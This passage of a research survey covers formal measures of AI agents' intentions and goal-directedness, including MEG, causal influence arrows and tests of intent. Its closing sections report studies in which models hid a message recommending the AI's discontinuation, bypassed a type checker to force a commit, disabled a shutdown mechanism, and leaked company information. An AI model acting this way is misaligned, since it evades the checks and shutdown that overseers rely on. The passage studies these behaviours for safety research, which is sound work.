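The impact incentive also depends less than the ICI on which part of a system the analyst calls the agent. Carey gives the example, suggested by Paul Christiano, of a simple reinforcement learner that estimates the expected reward of each action and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the whole learner is the agent and the reward is its utility, it may have an ICI on the next state of its environment. If the agent is only the component that picks the action, and its utility is the estimate, the next state is a side effect and the agent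 has no ICI on it. The learner affects its environment in the same way in both cases, and an impact incentive on the next state is possible in both.

A distance omits direction by definition. If better recommendations raise satisfaction by 1 and advertisements lower it by 1, the distance is 1 in both cases. An analyst can recover the direction by averaging the difference $X_\pi - X_{\pi'}$ instead, but then opposite changes cancel. For a recommender that pushes left-wing users further left and right-wing users equally far to the right, the average difference is zero even though the average distance is positive. Both averages are therefore worth reporting.

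Carey also suggests comparing the distributions of *X* under the two policies, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. In the earlier recommender example, political posts leave 60% of users heated and apolitical posts leave 10% heated, so the divergence is 1.08 bits. In the other population, the figures are 40% and 90%, and the divergence is also 1.08 bits, although political posts there leave users calmer than apolitical posts do.

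Some changes in users' behavior don't affect the divergence. When the earlier chatbot manipulates its users, everyone who would have asked it to stop asks it to continue, and everyone who would have asked it to continue asks it to stop. The share of users who ask it to stop is one half with or without the manipulation, so the divergence is zero.

### Bits along an arrow

Researchers in causal inference have also tried to measure the strength of an arrow without referring to an agent. A common choice is the *average causal effect*. If *X* and *Y* are 0 or 1, this is the probability that *Y* = 1 after setting *X* to 1, minus that probability after setting *X* to 0. Its sign shows the direction of the average effect. But Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, reject this measure because it can be zero when *X* has a strong effect. For example, if *Y* = *X*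 ⊕ *Z* and *Z* is a fair coin, changing *X* always changes *Y*, but raises it in half the cases and lowers it in the other half.

For their own measure, they cut the arrow from *X* to *Y* and replace *Y*'s input from *X* with random values that have the same distribution as *X* but are independent of its actual value. The strength of the arrow is the KL divergence between the original distribution of all the variables and the distribution after the cut. They illustrate this with a vaccine that works less well in elderly people, who are also more likely to ask for it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random. With data and an estimated function for *Y*, an analyst can simulate the cut by shuffling the recorded values of *X* among the cases and recalculating *Y*.

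In the exclusive-or example, the arrow from *X* to *Y* has a strength of 1 bit if *X* is also a fair coin, so the measure detects the influence that the average causal effect misses. But the strength can't be negative. If half of the chatbot's users ask it to stop, the arrow from the request to the chatbot's decision has a strength of 1 bit whether the chatbot always obeys or always does the opposite. The average causal effect of the request is +1 if it always obeys and −1 if it always does the opposite. If the chatbot tosses a coin to decide whether to obey, the average causal effect is 0, but the strength is still 1 bit.

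Another difficulty is that an agent may always make the same decision. If a recommender always shows political posts, feeding the cut wire with the same distribution changes nothing, so the arrow from posts to opinions has a strength of zero. Janzing and colleagues distinguish this *factual* influence from *potential* influence, which is the information an arrow would carry if *X* varied in the most informative way. For the recommender, the potential influence on opinions is about 0.22 bits in both populations. Janzing and colleagues prefer factual influence because it depends less on rare values of *X*, for which data are scarce, but potential influence is more useful to an analyst who wants to know what an agent could do.

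*Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that Schamberg and colleagues have extended the arrow measure to indirect and path-specific influence. Other information measures apply to whole agents. *Empowerment* measures an agent's influence on its surroundings, and *plasticity* measures their influence on the agent. According to *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026), the logarithm of the number of states limits empowerment, and the logarithm of the number of actions limits plasticity. A chatbot that can only continue or stop therefore has a plasticity of at most 1 bit per decision. Its plasticity is the same whether it obeys every request or defies every request.

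None of these measures in bits depends on what the influence is worth to the agent. If the revenue from each unit of viewing time fell to a thousandth of what it was, autoplay would have the same effect on viewing time and the same strength in bits, as long as the agent still used it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how well a candidate utility function predicts an agent's behaviour. They call this measure *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does.

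The calculation requires a prediction of how an agent with a given utility would behave. If the prediction were always the optimal policy, it would exclude agents that pursue a goal but make mistakes. So for each level of expected utility that an agent could attain, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that attains it. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision, these policies have the form

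$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, u(d, s))}{\sum_{d'} \exp(\beta\, u(d', s))}$$

where *u*(*d*, *s*) is the expected utility of decision *d* after observation *s*. The number β describes how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. A negative β means that it favours the worse options.

MEG is the accuracy of the best-fitting policy of this kind, compared with a random guess:

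$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D \big(\log \pi_\beta(D \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n_D}\big)\Big]$$

The expectation is over what the agent actually does, and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision *D*. In a task with several steps, *u* must also include the value of later decisions, which an algorithm calculates by working backwards from the end.

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The candidate utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = log 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets log ½ = −0.69, so MEG is the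 difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. These figures use natural logarithms, so 0.69 equals 1 bit.

MEG is zero for a random policy and for any utility that the agent can't affect. Its maximum is the sum of log $n_D$ over all the decisions, so it grows with the size of the task. If the 80% mouse faced the same choice a hundred times, its MEG would be 19, far more than the perfect mouse gets for a single choice. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed, and more decisions provide more evidence, but MEG doesn't measure how much is at stake for the agent.

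### Pursuing a goal or its opposite

MEG's score doesn't depend on the units of utility. Doubling the utility halves the best-fitting β, so the same policies are available to fit the behaviour. If β were fixed at 1, the formula would predict that the mouse gets the cheese 88% of the time with the original utility and 98% of the time with twice that utility. A mouse that always gets the cheese would then look more goal-directed after the doubling, although its behaviour is the same.

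But the invariance theorem holds for every nonzero factor, including negative ones. Multiplying the utility by −1 changes β to −β, and the set of available policies stays the same. A mouse that moves *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore scores 0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese, and one that always moves away scores 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues know this. A footnote says that the unsigned score fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident. It then offers a correction for those who would prefer a negative score for doing badly on purpose, which is to multiply MEG by the sign of

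$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]$$

For the mouse, random movement has an expected utility of 0. Moving towards the cheese 80% of the time has an expected utility of 0.6, so the corrected score is +0.19. Moving away 80% of the time has an expected utility of −0.6 and a score of −0.19. Multiplying the utility by a positive factor still leaves the score unchanged, and multiplying it by a negative factor now reverses the score's sign, as it should.

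The correction requires no extra computation. MacDermott and colleagues show that the fit is a concave function of β whose slope at β = 0 equals the difference in the footnote. So the best-fitting β is positive if the policy does better than random and negative if it does worse. Their algorithm returns only the unsigned score, but it finds this β while computing that score, so an analyst can read the sign from it.

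The correction can also distinguish better recommendations from autoplay, as long as the candidate utility is the principal's *V* and not the agent's *U*. The agent gets +0.69 for better recommendations and −0.69 for autoplay, compared with 0.69 for both without the correction. But the corrected score has two weaknesses. The agent also gets −0.69 for not hiring curators, because a random choice would have hired them half the time, even though subscribers are no worse off than if the agent did nothing. And autoplay would still score −0.69 if subscribers lost a thousandth as much, since MEG doesn't depend on the scale of *V*.

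A single positive or negative sign may not adequately describe a whole policy either. A mouse that always turns left pursues cheese on the left and avoids cheese on the right. It gets the cheese half the time, so its score is zero with or without the correction. An agent that helped its principal in half of all cases and did equal harm in the other half could also score zero.

### When the utility is unknown

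An analyst may suspect that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know in which direction. For such cases, MacDermott and colleagues calculate MEG for every utility function in a class and take the highest score. The class might, for example, contain all utility functions of a chosen target variable. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, rescaling leaves only three functions: one that is higher when the mouse gets it, one that is higher when it doesn't, and one that is the same either way.

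Here the sign correction no longer distinguishes the mouse that avoids cheese from the mouse that seeks it. The first mouse scores −0.19 for wanting the cheese and +0.19 for wanting to miss it, so its highest score is 0.19, the same as the second mouse's. The analyst has to report which utility function gave the highest score, along with the score itself, because that function shows the direction.

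MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a variable *X* d-separates an agent's decisions from a later target, the agent's score for *X* is at least as high as its score for the target. This holds even when an agent with an ICI on *X* wants *X* to be high in some circumstances and low in others, and so may not seem to have any goal for *X*. The proof gives each value of *X* a utility equal to the expected utility of the target that follows from it. An agent that is goal-directed with respect to next week must therefore also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow.

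The class of utility functions must not be too broad. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out, in a related framework, that if we allow any utility function, we can regard anything that determines a variable's behaviour as an agent. In MEG, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would be uninformative.

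### Experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The agent gets 10 points at the goal, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. For the unknown-utility version, they used a small neural network to represent possible utility functions of the agent's position.

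In one experiment, the agent took a random action with probability ε and an optimal one otherwise.

| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random. The slight rise in the known-utility score at the end may be numerical error, or the agent may have been doing worse than random by then, if its occasional purposeful moves took it close to the cliff. Because the score is unsigned, it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

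In the other experiment, the agent's policy was optimal but the goal grew from one square to four. The known-utility score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. More policies achieve a larger goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal. With one goal square, it was 34.3, which is lower than the known-utility score. The true maximum can't be lower, because the class of utility functions includes the true one, but the algorithm may fail to find the best function, so its result is only a lower bound.

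Neither experiment included a policy that deliberately did badly, so neither tests the sign correction. MacDermott and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and list several limitations. Computing MEG requires being able to run different policies in the environment, and may be intractable for large problems. The score also depends on which situations the agent meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment.

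### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG ignores differences in capability. A clumsy mouse that tries as hard as it can may reach the cheese only 80% of the time. Their own score therefore compares an agent's performance *R* with the best that an agent of the same capability could achieve:

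$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{best}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

The score has no units and is negative for an agent that does worse than random. The clumsy mouse scores 1, and a mouse that could always get the cheese but does so only 80% of the time scores 0.6.

They applied the score to eight language models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. A separate task tested how accurately the same model could estimate a single height, and a simulation then estimated the towers it would have built if it had fully used that skill. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

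*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses MEG but uses other measures, including the Jensen–Shannon divergence between an agent's policy and the optimal one. This is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that compares each distribution with the average of the two. Although it is never negative, it can distinguish a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it, because it compares the mouse's policy with the optimal policy rather than a random one. The table compares the scores for mice that are all able to reach the cheese every time.

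| Moves towards the cheese | MEG | MEG with sign | GD | Divergence from optimal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | 0.69 | +0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.6 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.6 | 0.61 |
| never | 0.69 | −0.69 | −1 | 1 |

Arghal and colleagues had a language model find its way through small mazes. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. They also decoded the model's internal representations of the maze, because a system may behave well in a test while having different goals.

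Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a more fundamental criticism. They argue that MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. An analyst must choose between candidate goals that differ in detail, such as eating this piece of cheese or eating any cheese, and MEG doesn't determine how detailed the goal should be. They also point out that when two mice compete for the same cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, which a diagram with one agent can't represent. Their criticism also applies to the sign. The mouse that avoids cheese has a negative score for the goal of eating cheese and a positive score for the goal of avoiding it, so the sign is meaningful only relative to the goal the analyst has chosen.

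For some purposes, the missing sign doesn't matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI system, first assumes that the system approximately maximises some objective, then makes four further assumptions for its calculations. A measure that is high for both a goal and its opposite can support the first assumption.

### Worlds that cannot both occur

Even with a suitable measure, the strength of an ICI is hard to estimate from data. The indirect effect depends on what would happen if a user saw political posts but held the opinion that apolitical posts would have produced, and no user is ever in that situation. Carey explains that such cross-world quantities belong to the third level of Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which covers comparisons between alternative histories of the same individual. The lower levels cover what we can learn by observing and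 by intervening.

For example, suppose each user has a hidden trait *T*, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The user's opinion *X* is 1 if heated and 0 if calm. A user clicks on a political post only if *X* = *T*, and never clicks on an apolitical post. After political posts, opinions are heated or calm at random. After apolitical posts, *X* = *T* for everyone in a "matched" population and *X* = 1 − *T* for everyone in a "mismatched" one.

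In both populations, the recommender shows political posts and half of the users click. If political posts had the same effect on opinions as apolitical posts, every user in the matched population would click and no user in the mismatched population would. The indirect effect is +0.5 in one population and −0.5 in the other. But unless the experimenter can observe *T*, every experiment that assigns posts, opinions or both gives the same results in the two populations. So even with unlimited experiments, the experimenter can't tell whether the recommender's influence on opinion raises or lowers its click rate.

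Some assumptions make estimation possible. One is that no hidden variable affects both *X* and the utility. The analyst can then combine two experiments. If *d*\* is the decision the agent makes and *d* is the alternative,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] = \sum_x P(X = x \mid \mathrm{do}(d)) \; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(D = d^*, X = x)]$$

This calculation gave 0.45 clicks for the earlier recommender. If there is a common cause that the analyst can measure, the same calculation still works within each group of similar users.

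It also helps to assume that the two routes to utility add up. For example, advertisers pay the video service 3 however satisfied its subscribers are. To find out what it would earn from advertisements that annoyed nobody, the service can turn off advertisements for some subscribers, measure the revenue from their satisfaction and add 3. This comes close to carrying out the thought experiment by Everitt and colleagues in which an agent has two copies of its decision. The method works even with hidden common causes, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It fails in the example with the trait *T*, where a click depends on the combination of post and opinion.

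Carey also cites Carroll and colleagues (2022), who give natural assumptions under which one can infer what a recommender's users would have clicked if their preferences had not shifted. Their method treats a user's opinion as a hidden variable and estimates it from gradual changes in behaviour over a long series of interactions.

The impact incentive has the same problem, because its distance compares the value of *X* for one individual under two policies. In an experiment comparing manipulated users of the chatbot with unmanipulated ones, half of each group would ask it to stop. This would happen if manipulation reversed every request, but also if it had no effect on anyone, so the average distance could be anything from 0 to 1. Carey recommends the KL divergence here because experiments can measure both distributions, though it is zero for this chatbot. Experiments can also measure the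 average signed change in *X*, which is the difference between two averages. Estimating which way an agent moves *X* on average therefore requires weaker assumptions than estimating how far it moves *X* for a typical person.

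## Intending an outcome and influencing a variable

An ICI concerns a variable, such as subscribers' satisfaction, whereas an intention concerns an outcome, such as satisfaction going up by 1. An analyst who knew what an agent intends would therefore know which way it is trying to move a variable, not just that it has some reason to control it.

### Affecting a variable and bringing about an outcome

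Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from a simple test: an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action been unable to affect that outcome. They give two cases where the test fails. In the first, a doctor removes part of a patient's cancerous lung because nothing else might save the patient, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if the operation could not affect whether the patient lived, so the test implies that the doctor intended the death, which the doctor certainly didn't. In the second, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. He would still plant the bomb if it could kill only one of them, so the test implies that he intends neither death.

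Their own definition has two steps. First, an agent intends to *affect* a set of variables if some other action would be at least as good once those variables were guaranteed the values that the chosen action gives them, and no smaller set has this property. The agent then also intends to affect each variable in the set. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both victims were certain to die anyway, but he would still have a reason if only one were. The smallest set therefore contains both deaths, and he intends to affect each. Second, the agent intends to *bring about* a value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers the value possible, and considers no better value possible. The doctor therefore intends a cure.

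Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, two schools and five clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and running either programme costs 1. The philanthropist chooses the first programme, for a utility of 8. Compared with doing nothing, the philanthropist intends to support both schools and clinics. But if the second programme is also an alternative, the philanthropist intends to support only schools, because if five schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 9, more than the first programme's 8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore let the analyst choose a *reference set* of alternatives, which is often just the default of doing nothing.

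### Guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the first step of the 2018 definition and replace the second. The original second step selects the best possible outcome even if the agent has no influence over it. Suppose a recommender earns utility when a user watches, and earns the most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The recommender can't make anyone fall asleep, but under the 2018 definition it intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that its choices produce.

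In the revised definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed under it too. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even though he knows the fire will destroy it. Lawyers call this kind of intent *direct*. *Indirect* intent also covers side effects that are almost certain.

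The graph alone shows that Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, because no path leads from the car to his utility. The graph isn't enough for a robot surgeon whose patient has a low chance of surviving an operation and no chance without one. If the patient survives, the robot intended this, because withholding surgery would have been just as good if it guaranteed survival. If the patient dies, the robot didn't intend the death, because guaranteeing death would not make withholding surgery any better. Survival and death are values of the same variable, and there is an ICI on that variable in both cases.

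The same test applies to the video service. If satisfaction were certain to rise by 1, doing nothing would earn the agent as much as better recommendations do, so it intends the rise. It likewise intends the extra viewing time when it uses autoplay. Advertisements lower satisfaction by 1 but earn the agent 2 overall. If satisfaction were certain to fall by 1 anyway, doing nothing would earn −1 rather than 2, so the agent doesn't intend the fall.

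We can add a node to the running model for the agent's other income or costs, *cD*. An agent that gains by acting then intends its effect on *X* exactly when *ab* is positive, which means that the effect raises its utility. An ICI requires only that *ab* is not zero. So in this model we can learn from intention, but not from an ICI, which way *X* moves and whether the movement serves the agent. We can't learn from intention whether the movement serves the principal, because intention doesn't depend on *e*.

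### Why the sets must be minimal

Agents often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, which she doesn't care about. Suppose each of the three benefits is worth 2 to her and the donation costs 3, so donating is worth 3. Keeping the money would be worth 2 if one benefit were guaranteed and 4 if two were, so she would keep it only if at least two were guaranteed. Any two benefits therefore form a minimal set, and she intends all three because each belongs to such a set. Without the minimality condition, we could add the newsletter to any pair of benefits, and she would count as intending to receive it.

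The same problem arises with chance. The formal definition therefore specifies the *settings*, or values of the noise terms, in which the agent intends an outcome. Let π be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ a policy from the reference set. For each variable in a set *Y*, let *W* list some settings. In those settings, the variable takes the value it would have under π, and in all others it behaves as usual. The agent intentionally causes these outcomes if

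$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\big[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

and the inequality fails for any smaller choice of variables or settings.

Suppose the robot's operation works in 20% of settings and survival is worth 1, so the left-hand side is 0.2. If the robot withholds surgery but the patient survives in those settings anyway, the right-hand side is also 0.2. The minimality condition excludes the settings where the operation fails, because the patient dies in them under either policy and adding them would change nothing.

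Because the definition applies to one setting at a time, an agent can intend opposite directions in different settings. In another example from Ward and colleagues, a spy sends signals to lure submarines into a minefield. The spy intends them to go east when the minefield is to the east and west when it is to the west. If a signal doesn't arrive and a submarine heads for the mines by chance, the spy didn't intend that outcome.

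### The direction disappears from the graph

Ward and colleagues prove that an intention to cause some outcome of *X* has the same graphical criterion as an ICI on *X*, namely a directed path from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

The soundness proof relies mainly on minimality. Without such a path, guaranteeing a value of *X* does not improve any alternative, so a minimal set never contains *X*. The completeness proof uses a copying model, like the one for ICIs, in which the agent intends *X* to be at its maximum.

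But flipping the sign of *X*, as before, turns every intention to raise *X* into an intention to lower it without changing the graph. So the graphical criterion leaves out the direction that the definition of intention includes. Finding a path shows only that the agent may intend some outcome of *X*, which could be high or low.

### Two optimal recommenders

Even an analyst who knows all the parameters may be unable to predict what the agent will intend. In the main example from Ward and colleagues, a user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and a recommender knows which. The recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Its utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise, and the user watches anything that is addictive or matches their taste.

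A helpful policy always matches the user's taste, and a manipulative policy always shows addictive content. Both have an expected utility of 1, so both are optimal. Two mixed policies, which match one taste and show addictive content to users with the other, are also optimal. The agent's utility therefore doesn't determine which policy it will follow.

The definition of intention also doesn't explain the choice between the manipulative policy and the helpful one. Compared with a policy of always showing the wrong genre, both have the same intended outcome, that the user watches. If we compare the manipulative policy with the helpful one, the agent intends nothing, because the helpful policy is already just as good without guaranteeing any outcome, so the minimal set is empty.

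Small changes would break the tie. If the recommender misjudged the taste of one user in ten, matching would be worth only 0.9, and the manipulative policy would be the only optimal one. If the recommender received 0.01 less for showing addictive content, the helpful policy would be the only optimal one. Ward and colleagues also describe a user who isn't tempted by addictive content, for whom only matching works. None of these changes concerns whether addictive content is bad for the user.

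We can tell the two policies apart by their intentions if we add a variable for the means. Let compulsion *C* be 1 if the recommender shows addictive content and 0 otherwise, and let the user watch if *C* = 1 or the content matches. If users would feel the compulsion anyway, showing the wrong genre would work just as well, so the manipulative recommender intends *C* = 1. The helpful recommender leaves *C* at 0 but doesn't intend this, because guaranteeing *C* = 0 would not make users watch the wrong genre. Both recommenders have the same graph, parameters and utility, so the analyst has to know the policy to tell them apart.

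### Adding and subtracting influence

The definitions so far start from a policy that the agent rejected and add the outcome that its chosen policy would have produced. Carey calls this *additive* intent and introduces a counterpart, *subtractive* intent, which starts from the chosen policy and takes away its influence. Let π\* be the chosen policy and π′ a policy with lower expected utility. There is additive intent to influence the variables in *Z* if *Z* is a minimal set for which

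$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{Z_{\pi^*}}] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

and subtractive intent if *Z* is a minimal set for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{Z_{\pi'}}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$$

Carey's version applies to whole variables instead of separate settings. Subtractive intent is closer to an ICI, because both start from the optimal policy and give *X* the value it would have under an alternative. But an ICI requires only that this substitution change expected utility, whereas subtractive intent requires that it lower expected utility to the alternative's level or below.

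The earlier recommender, which chose between political and apolitical posts, shows how much this matters. The table gives expected clicks with the original numbers, then with one number changed.

| Click probabilities | Political posts | Apolitical posts | Apolitical posts, opinions as after political ones | Political posts, opinions as after apolitical ones | Intent to influence opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
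| original | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 | neither kind |
| calm users never click on political posts | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.09 | subtractive |
| heated users click on every apolitical post | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.45 | additive |

All three rows have an ICI on opinions. With the original numbers, the recommender gains 0.25 clicks through its influence on opinions, but it has no intent of either kind to influence them. Political posts would still get more clicks than apolitical ones if apolitical posts heated opinions just as much, or if political posts heated them as little as apolitical posts do.

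However, this result depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. Suppose the analyst adds a node for the headline that the user sees, which is political exactly when the post is, and routes the direct effect of posts on clicks through it. Guaranteeing both a political headline and the resulting opinions makes apolitical posts worth 0.70, while guaranteeing only one of the two is not enough. The minimal set now includes opinions, so the recommender has additive intent to influence them. It also has subtractive intent. The recommender and its users have not changed, and the ICI is the same size as before.

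Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same sensitivity in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has a variable for his death but not for hitting him, that person intends to kill him. They conclude that intention is "very much model dependent".

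Carey proves that additive and subtractive intent both have the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive (ICI), so neither concept lets the graph show the direction of an agent's influence.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

These definitions depend on what the agent believes and values, which an observer of a trained system can rarely inspect. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test. The observer fixes an outcome that the agent's policy produced and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of outcomes and settings would have had this effect, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the test agrees with the original definition for an agent that behaves optimally under every intervention and departs from the reference policy only when it strictly gains.

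Ward and colleagues apply the test to experiments by Langosco and colleagues (2022) and Shah and colleagues (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right end, still ran to the end when the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by this test it intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that checking every minimal set is infeasible.

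Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, using single conversations instead of repeated trials. They told it to make the user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but carried on when the user had said "apple". The variable in both cases is the word the user says, so the test singled out one value of it. In another conversation, a user who might be having a heart attack asked about taking aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to seek help. Without response rates, though, these conversations are more illustrations than measurements.

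One of their conversations shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added, "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended the user to learn how to make explosives. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the mention may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence changed GPT-4's understanding or priorities as well as fixing the outcome.

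*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes a graded measure called the *intention quotient*, which avoids treating one changed response as proof of intention. The quotient is close to 1 when an agent's behaviour gives strong evidence of intention. If the record of a harmful incident is inconclusive, the method generates counterfactual versions of the incident to provide more evidence.

### Tests on later models

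Researchers have since run larger experiments, though none applies the formal definition exactly. In the largest, *Propensity Inference* (April 2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues collected 628,653 samples from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In each workplace, the model could do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the situation independently and estimated how each affected the odds of such behaviour.

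One feature was whether the action would achieve its apparent purpose. Making the action ineffective resembles Carey's subtractive test, because the action stays available but no longer influences the outcome. An agent that acted only to bring about that outcome should then stop. The effect was small, which Järviniemi and colleagues interpret as some evidence that the behaviour was not driven mainly by its consequences. They don't know whether the models understood that the action would fail. The researchers had signalled this more subtly than other features, such as threats.

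They also checked the direction of each effect against their predictions. Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with what people wanted, increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92% of the cases with a significant effect. The effects of human oversight and of whether the action would work were much less consistent in direction. So knowing that a model responds to a feature of its situation was often not enough to predict which way it would respond.

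In *Why did my model do that?* (2026), Aditya and Gerson found behaviour with several motives, like Alice's donation. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product for mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model revealed this in the email 65% of the time. The rate fell to 35% when they removed the ethically troubling content, and by at most about 10 percentage points when they removed any other single consideration, such as legal risk. It fell to about 3% only when they removed several together. An investigator who removed one motive at a time, and ruled out each one whose removal didn't stop the behaviour, would have wrongly ruled out all of them.

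Disclosure also depended on the recipient. The model disclosed the surveillance 88% of the time when writing to the company's board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to a landlord. If its only aim had been to stop the surveillance, it should have told the regulator more often. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the differences were partly due to the recipient's financial stake in the company. In its explanations, the model endorsed many motives, and the one it mentioned most often was not the one with the largest effect.

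A related paper, *Model Incrimination* (2026), examines whether models that take shortcuts do so on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a 2026 post about the same research, describes a test in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to commit a small change to a software library. A type checker blocked the commit because the library already contained many errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed the check instead of fixing them. The investigators reasoned that if the model was avoiding work, it would bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. They also considered whether the model mistakenly believed it should leave the errors alone. When they asked it what someone else should do in the same situation, it never recommended leaving them alone.

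That is good evidence that the model intended to save effort, but not that it knew it was acting against the user's wishes. When the investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, it was no more likely to choose a narrow review after taking a shortcut. They found no substantial evidence of misalignment but warned that the model may have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice.

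The post also lists ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more innocent explanation. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like an intention to stay running. The behaviour disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.
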